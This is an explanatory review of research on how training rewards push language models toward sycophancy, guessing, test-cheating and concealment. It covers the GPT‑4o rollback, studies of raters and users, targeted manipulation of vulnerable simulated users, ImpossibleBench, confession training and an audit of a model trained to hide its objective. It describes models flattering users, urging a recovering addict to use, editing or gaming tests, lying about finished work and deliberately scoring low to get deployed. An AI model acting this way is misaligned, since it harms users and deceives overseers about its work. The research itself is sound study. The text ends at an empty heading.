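OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with several weighted reward signals. They reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

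This can happen even if the main signal is as accurate as before. Suppose a correct but unwelcome answer scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 0.6 points lower on users' clicks. If clicks have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more in total when

0.6w > 0.2(1 − w),

or when clicks carry more than a quarter of the weight. OpenAI's accounts include neither the real weights nor the scores, so they don't reveal how much reward an honest answer lost. OpenAI also didn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

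The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI didn't catch this before release because none of its tests measured sycophancy. The results looked good both in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it partly repeated the error in the reward, because users who reward flattery during training will also reward it during a test.

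Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

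OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, because a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users.

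The update changed that default for everyone. A model that praised and agreed with everyone could have received the extra thumbs-up clicks, as long as most users liked this or the rest seldom clicked thumbs-down. OpenAI had seen that memory of a user's earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

### How often raters prefer agreement

Researchers had already found a preference for agreement in the ratings of paid workers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models. A language model labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which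 answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also helped.

They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred the correction, and the agreeable answer won only 45% of the time even on the hardest misconceptions. An honest model could therefore avoid much of the loss in reward by explaining its corrections. The test also put honest answers at an unusual disadvantage, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts.

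Crowd workers who compared the explained corrections with the agreeable answers mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, and they could not look anything up. Their mistakes therefore mainly show how hard it was to recognise a persuasive falsehood, and are little evidence of how people react to being contradicted.

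Newer measurements show that the preference for agreement depends heavily on whose ratings developers collect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used, paid workers chose answers as if they had made the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena's preferences come from visitors to that website, and Community Alignment's come from people in five countries who chose among four answers. A language model scored how strongly each answer validated the user.

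| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference for valid factual claims | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

The last two columns subtract the share of preferred answers that were less agreeable from the share that were more agreeable.

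When two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 59% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 in reward. But many of these wins were deserved, because agreeing with a valid claim is also honest.

The last column is more relevant to honesty because it covers claims that an honest model should challenge. On those claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. As the stakes increased, the difference in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Differences in the raters, their instructions or the questions could explain these contrasts.

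The wording of an automated judge's instructions can also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that would make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by only 2.95 percentage points, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

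### How users rate a flattering assistant

People may react differently when the answer is about their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants rated the disapproving reply's quality 0.64 points lower in one experiment and 0.90 points lower in the other, on a seven-point scale. If the commenters were right, these figures are a fair estimate of how much lower people rate an honest reply than a flattering one.

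In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and the critical version scored 0.46 points lower. This is weaker evidence about honesty, because an honest chatbot would sometimes have taken the user's side. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done.

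Many participants did not seem to notice the flattery. They described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. No personal trait the researchers measured, such as personality or attitude to AI, significantly changed how much people preferred the flattering replies. If people are this similar, a model that always took the user's side would get most of the available reward.

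However, more flattery does not always earn higher ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. On five-point scales, the version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 0.64 points lower than the ordinary version for satisfaction and 0.52 points lower for trust. But the two versions told to flatter did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already matched users' stated views 72–80% of the time in separate tests.

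In another test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their ratings don't show exactly how much approval a model loses by giving a true answer. The policy questions had no agreed right answers, and participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its disagreement.

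In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies to workplace and personal conflicts. Ratings rose as the replies went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when the replies became sycophantic. An honest answer in a supportive tone might therefore lose little in ratings compared with a flattering one, though the tone alone would not help if the user rejected the answer's main point.

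Users also differ in what they want. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% liked the flattering one best, and they were more likely to say it understood them best. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

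Suppose a chatbot earned 1 point whenever it used the user's favourite style. Flattering everyone would earn an average of 0.546 points. A chatbot that could predict each user's favourite style would average 1 point, with the extra 0.454 coming from users who prefer a neutral or challenging style. Modelling users does not always lead to dishonesty, but it lets a chatbot flatter only the users who will reward it.

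### Learning which users to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce this kind of selective behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users. In most tasks, another copy of the same model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

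The researchers first made all the simulated users reward bad behaviour. The model had mostly behaved well before training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted approval to drink, gamble or steal, and agreeing with extreme political views. It also played down the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful. When a booking failed, it often claimed success, because users could not see the error. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. These experiments show what such feedback can teach a model, but they don't measure how often real users give it, since no real people took part and the booking system failed every time.

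The researchers then made only some of the users susceptible, in a task where people brought personal problems to a therapy chatbot. Each conversation started with notes on the user's background and character, which suggested that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and described the others as independent. Only susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful wishes. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

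In an example from a model trained with 10% susceptible users, a man recovering from methamphetamine addiction asked whether a small dose would help him through his working week. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but challenged the idea when they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family. Before the harmful reply, the model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". The researchers caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

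How the researchers selected training examples may help explain how so few users could have so much influence. If they selected from all users' conversations together, and the susceptible users gave the highest ratings, 2% of the conversations could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples.

The model did not need to understand gullibility to do this. In one variation, the notes indicated that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more cautious. A rule of encouraging people who like red is a very crude model of the user but, unlike a habit of encouraging everyone, it predicts how a particular user will rate the answer.

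In another variation, both kinds of user began with identical notes and messages, so the model could tell them apart only from what they said later in the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. It had learned to predict from users' replies how they would rate it, though it often misjudged them.

### Remedies that hid the problem

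Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy task. But they improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

Those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour anyway. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A model that misleads only certain users can pass a test if nothing in the questions suggests that such a user is asking. OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy could miss targeted flattery for the same reason, unless they include the kinds of user the model has learned to flatter.

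The researchers also had a stronger model filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed the blatant cases, but the trained model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler tactic, even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

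### When it pays to tell users apart

The value of modelling users depends on how they are divided. Let s be the share who reward flattery. Compared with an honest answer, flattery gains g points with these users and loses l points with the others. The reward advantages are

flattering everyone: s·g − (1 − s)·l

flattering only those who reward it: s·g.

A policy without information about individual users can flatter everyone or no one, whichever earns more reward. Perfect information about users increases that reward by the smaller of s·g and (1 − s)·l. The table shows the result when g and l are both 1.

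| Share who reward flattery | Advantage of flattering everyone | Advantage of flattering only those who reward it | Extra reward from telling users apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A model gains nothing from information about its users if they all react to flattery alike, and it gains the most if they are evenly split. When 2% of users are susceptible, the information adds an average of only 0.02 to the reward, but a model that treats all users the same way can't get this extra reward. Varying the raters, a remedy Cotra discussed, therefore discourages only indiscriminate flattery.

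Flattering the wrong users can cancel the gain from flattering susceptible ones. Suppose a policy flatters 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others, the rates at which the model behaved harmfully when both kinds of user began identically. If half of all users are susceptible, the policy's advantage is 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.275. If only 2% are, the advantage falls to −0.181, and the policy would have to flatter fewer than about 1.5% of the other users for its advantage to be positive. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the model's error rates to change with the share of susceptible users. Targeting a small minority therefore requires clear evidence about each user, such as the notes in the therapy task.

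Williams and colleagues point out that a model generally has no information about the particular paid rater who will score it, so it can use only tactics that work on raters in general. The main exception is when raters hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's did for HH-RLHF, because their messages may reveal what they like.

Products that remember their users give a model much more information about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, so part of the effect of personal context did not depend on accurate information about the user. The test did not examine whether training on user feedback had caused either effect.

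## Graders that give no credit for admitting ignorance or failure

An automatic grader can penalise honesty through a simple scoring rule, even if flattery doesn't affect its scores. Many graders award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so a model that admits it doesn't know the answer, or couldn't complete the task, scores no better than one that got it wrong.

### What a guess is worth

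Language models sometimes confidently state invented facts, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with the text that models first learn from. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't use the birthdays it knows to work out one it has barely seen. Under some assumptions, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained on it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual scoring discourages this.

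Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average, so it beats admitting ignorance however unsure the model is. For example, a model asked for someone's birthday would average 1/365 of a point by picking a date at random.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess earns an average of

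p − (1 − p)·L.

This is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if p is above L/(1 + L). To make abstaining the better choice below a chosen confidence t, a designer sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would give guessing a positive expected score at any confidence above 67%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the correct figure in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and point out that a grader can create the same incentive by awarding t points for abstaining and deducting nothing for errors.

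### Benchmarks that reward guessing

The 2025 paper reviewed ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, in which models try to fix faults in real software. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4, but a fair reply with factual errors should get a 5 or 6.

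Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, methods and models, so these scores can influence training even though they are not training rewards. Grading affects training more directly when developers train a model by checking its final answers against a key, because a checker that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guessing on every question.

The 2026 paper gives figures for how much guessing can earn. The researchers gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. They also ran GPT-5-mini with an added instruction that explained the scoring, under which abstaining received no reward.

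| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, with the scoring stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 21.8 | −54.9 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

GPT-5-mini lost 5.8 points of accuracy by abstaining, so guessing earned about 0.058 more reward per question. The loss put it behind o4-mini, which it slightly outscored when both models guessed. Only about 9% of its additional guesses were right. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the same guesses would have lowered its score by 50 points.

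Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model can collect the extra reward by answering every question, without knowing anything about its grader. No policy with the same knowledge can do better, so this kind of scoring does not by itself favour a policy that predicts its evaluator over one that always guesses out of habit.

A model could score higher by predicting the grader if scoring rules varied and the questions did not state them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, half the questions have no penalty for a wrong answer, the other half deduct 3 points, and the model is 40% sure of each answer. Guessing every time earns an average of −0.5 points per question and abstaining every time earns 0, while guessing only when there is no penalty earns 0.2. Kalai and colleagues recommend an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in each question. Every model would then know the rule without having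 to predict it. Guessing would also be compatible with honesty, because readers have no reason to treat an answer as knowledge when the question asks for a best guess.

The researchers also tested how the scoring rule would affect a developer's decision to adopt a remedy for hallucination. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the remedy raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty in the questions did not make the models reliable at identifying which ones they could answer correctly. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have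 done better by never answering.

Some scoring has changed since the 2025 survey. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, reports how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a fully correct answer. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra measures will be enough while the main scores still reward guessing.

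### How raters treat expressions of doubt

People who compare answers may also penalise doubt, even when no scoring rule requires it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with expressions of certainty only 0.82. Hedged statements scored lowest, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of research on how models express doubt, reports that their scores were negative. The review attributes this to a bias in the human preference data. The raters marked down hedged answers, but they did not favour emphatic ones, as expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the answers they rejected than in those they chose.

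Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Bias After Another* that a good reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. Some preference for plain answers is reasonable, because a plain correct answer is more useful than a hedged one, but preferring a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one is clearly a mistake. They tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

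An honest model that hedges when unsure would lose reward from these reward models whether its answer was right or wrong. Leaving out the hedge is therefore another fixed habit that raises reward. But the results measure how often the reward models preferred plain answers, not how much reward a model would lose by hedging in training.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias fairly easily. They found the average difference between the reward models' internal activations on hedged and plain answers, and removed that component before the models calculated a score. Each corrected model scored plain answers higher on questions where it had ranked the original answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The reward models therefore already had useful information about when doubt was appropriate,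 but their bias against hedging had hidden it.

### Programs that can pass only by cheating

A programming model is in a similar position when passing a test requires violating the specification. The honest response is to report the conflict, but a model that does so fails the test. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such conflicts deliberately by having a language model alter the tests for 349 software repair tasks from SWE-bench and 103 self-contained puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

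In the "one-off" version of each task, one expected result is wrong, so a test that should require 4 might require 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the wrong one, so the program has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. For the repair tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the original solution or an unchanged program could pass. They instructed models not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. A pass therefore indicates cheating, and an honest model should score zero.

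GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repair tasks. It passed 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. Models cheated much less on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite being told not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. Some of their programs recognised the input from a particular test and returned the result it required. Others counted how many times a test had called a function and gave a different result the second time. GPT-5 also wrote a value that counted as equal to any text. Rogero notes that some models reason explicitly about fooling a grader, but these tricks required only that the model could read the test. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero. Even a very good predictor could not guess an arbitrary wrong number, so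 this result does not show that the models were unable to predict a grader.

*ImpossibleBench* tested finished models and did not train them, but similar faults in training tasks could strongly reinforce cheating. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an impossible task, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. If all eight are honest, they all score 0 and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If one cheats and scores 1, the average is 0.125. The cheating attempt is then 0.875 above average and each honest attempt is 0.125 below it, so training makes cheating more likely. The effect on the model's average reward across all tasks could still be tiny. If 1% of training tasks were impossible and the model cheated successfully on 54% of them, cheating would raise that average by only 0.0054.

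### Instructions and a way to stop

Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on the puzzles than on the repair tasks. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the conflicting puzzles with looser instructions, but on 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting repair tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

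Giving models a recognised way to stop sharply reduced cheating by OpenAI's models. In the standard set-up, a model that failed a test received feedback and had to keep going, even if it had already explained the problem. In the modified version, it could submit a phrase that asked for human help and ended the task. On the conflicting repair tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These models had not been rewarded for stopping, so the change reflects habits they already had.

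Instructions don't always reduce reward hacking. Rogero reproduces 2025 results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% after METR added "Please do not cheat", and rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Newer models still cheat when honest work would fail. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and the best model passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. When the researchers allowed internet access but prohibited cheating, automated judges flagged the three stronger models on 20–36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code. The researchers considered the judges unreliable, so these rates are approximate. In a test by the evaluation company Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 lied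 about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

Cheating can greatly affect how capable a model appears. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that loopholes in tests effectively penalise models that follow the intent of their instructions more closely.

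### Rewarding a separate confession

One way to remove the penalty on admitting failure is to score the admission separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early trial of this method with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is prompted to list the instructions its answer should have followed, say whether it followed each, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

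Suppose a model earns 1 point for a program that tricks its tests, but would earn 0 if it admitted the trick in its answer. If it admits the trick in a separate confession instead, it keeps the point and can earn more by describing the trick accurately. This method leaves the reward for cheating in place, as does inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that such tricks are acceptable.

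The confession's judge can also make mistakes, so the model might earn reward by lying to it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth will usually be the easier way to score well. In its example, an honest solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. A model that has used the trick could deny it and might fool the confession's judge half the time. It could instead point to the exact line of code that made the tests pass, which is easy to check. If the judge accepted that admission 90% of the time, honesty would earn 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.5 for denial.

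OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, which often fooled the judge. As training continued, the judge became less accurate at spotting broken instructions, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had broken the instructions. This supports the argument in the case of faults that are easy to check once someone points them out.

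Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of those violations. OpenAI found that most of these failures to confess came from confusion, such as not noticing a mistake, rather than an attempt to mislead.

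Confession training did not improve confessions on every test. In one test, the model learned that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues report that its confessions on this test seemed to get worse after training. In most cases counted as failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly about what people ask but not about what they don't know to ask.

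Asking a model about its conduct seems to be much less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that models did not consistently admit attempts to cheat when asked. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. These experiments examined self-reports in general, so they did not directly test confession training.

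The main objection to confessions concerns faults that a judge can't find. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that honesty is probably the easiest policy for today's models but doubts that this will last. If a model falsely reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer. On this view, confession training should work while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. A model that predicted its judge well could confess to the faults the judge would recognise and leave out the rest, much as the human-predicting reporter in the vault would report only the thefts that people could detect.

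## A reward model with 52 known biases

A model that predicts its evaluator could exploit an error it has only read about, while a fixed habit gains reward only from errors that the model was rewarded for exploiting in training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used this difference to check what they had taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They had trained it to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, so that other researchers could practise uncovering a hidden objective.

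### Documents about an invented study

The researchers made up 52 biases for reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate and to Python code with unconventional variable names, and lower scores to health advice that recommended seeing a doctor. Another Claude model then wrote 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered these biases. In that world, users disliked the behaviour that reward models favoured.

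After training on the documents, the model gave the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the study an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% before. But it exploited the biases hardly more often than before, so the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other five. The held-out biases favoured:

- colour words in Spanish answers
- compliments to the user in Chinese answers
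- extra rhymes about the task after a poem
- discussions of the environment that left out climate change
- advice to call 911 at the end of discussions of law.

To produce example answers, the researchers told the model to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan each answer in private notes. They then deleted the instruction and the notes, and trained the model to give the same answers without them. They also removed conversations where a held-out bias could have applied, leaving about 74,000 examples.

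The model then went through a short stage of reinforcement learning, which gave higher rewards to answers that exploited the trained biases and ignored the held-out ones. This stage also taught the model to conceal its objective, because the reward fell sharply if an answer mentioned reward-model errors. One of the 47 trained biases was that reward models supposedly give lower scores to such admissions.

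### Exploiting biases it had only read about

The researchers measured how often the model exploited a bias when it had the chance, for example what share of its recipes contained chocolate. The starting rates are above zero because some ordinary answers happen to fit a bias.

| Stage of training | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
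| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Exploitation of the held-out biases rose by 28 percentage points, although it was not rewarded. In a version of the model that had not been trained on the documents, it rose by only 3 points. Most of the increase therefore depended on the documents. Results were similar with two other sets of five held-out biases.

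The researchers found that a few of the example answers had exploited held-out biases by mistake, so they trained another version without example answers. Its exploitation of held-out biases still rose. This doesn't completely rule out accidental reinforcement, because some answers during reinforcement learning may have exploited a trained bias and a held-out one at the same time.

Another test used biases that were not in the documents. The model received several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favoured a feature such as code blocks or the word "riveting", and then answered a question about a different article. For comparison, the researchers also attributed the same preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians and physicists. By the end of training, the model was more likely to adopt a preference attributed to reward models. Versions not trained on the documents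 also developed this tendency, though more weakly on average, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Why a model of the evaluator goes further

Suppose an evaluator makes 52 errors that come up equally often, and a model gets 1 point for exploiting each one. A model whose habits exploit 47 of them gets about 90% of the available points. If training has rewarded only 10 of the errors, a model relying on habits gets about 19%, while a model that knows about all 52 could get every point. Predicting the evaluator therefore helps most when training has covered few of the errors.

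Developers who notice chocolate in every recipe can train that habit away, but a model that aims at the evaluator's approval could stop adding chocolate and still exploit the next error it learns about. It could also stop exploiting an error without further training if it learned that developers had corrected that error.

In a blog post also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the researchers argue that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. They conclude that the model exploits the held-out biases to get a high score. But the documents attributed all 52 biases to the same Oxford study, so the model might have learned to act out its findings without aiming for a high score. The news-article test is better evidence against this explanation because the new biases had no connection to the study.

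That part of the result was harder to reproduce. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model with publicly available weights, on the same documents. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. The better answers exploited more of the trained biases. This model also became more likely to exploit five held-out biases. In the news-article test, however, it favoured reward models' preferences only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The equivalent difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku had grown by 11 percentage points over training.

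The training method also mattered. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama only to imitate the better answers, it exploited held-out biases less often than it had after training on the documents. They suggest that some of these answers didn't exploit a held-out bias when they could have, which taught the model not to exploit it. Training on pairs of better and worse answers would avoid this problem because usually neither answer exploited the held-out bias, so the difference between them still taught the model to exploit biases in general.

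The researchers also found an internal feature of Llama that was active both when the model exploited several unrelated biases and when it read the documents. This suggests a shared mechanism, but a model that was acting out the study's findings might also have such a mechanism.

### What the researchers built in

The experiment shows that a language model that exploits some of an evaluator's errors can also exploit others that it has never been rewarded for exploiting. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce this tendency, because the example answers came from a model that had been told to maximise its score. The documents also stated every bias outright. In ordinary training, a model would have to infer most errors from its rewards, although it could read published research on some.

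The experiment also does not measure a reward advantage over an honest policy. The researchers simulated the reward because real reward models penalise the 52 behaviours. An honest answer would probably have scored higher with a real reward model. Without one to keep the answers sensible, the answers became increasingly incoherent with longer training.

The audit showed how hard it can be to tell whether an AI has learned a model of its evaluator or just a set of habits. Four teams investigated the Claude model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the documents and worked out the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. It noticed odd behaviour but could not rule out that developers had trained in each quirk separately.

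### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

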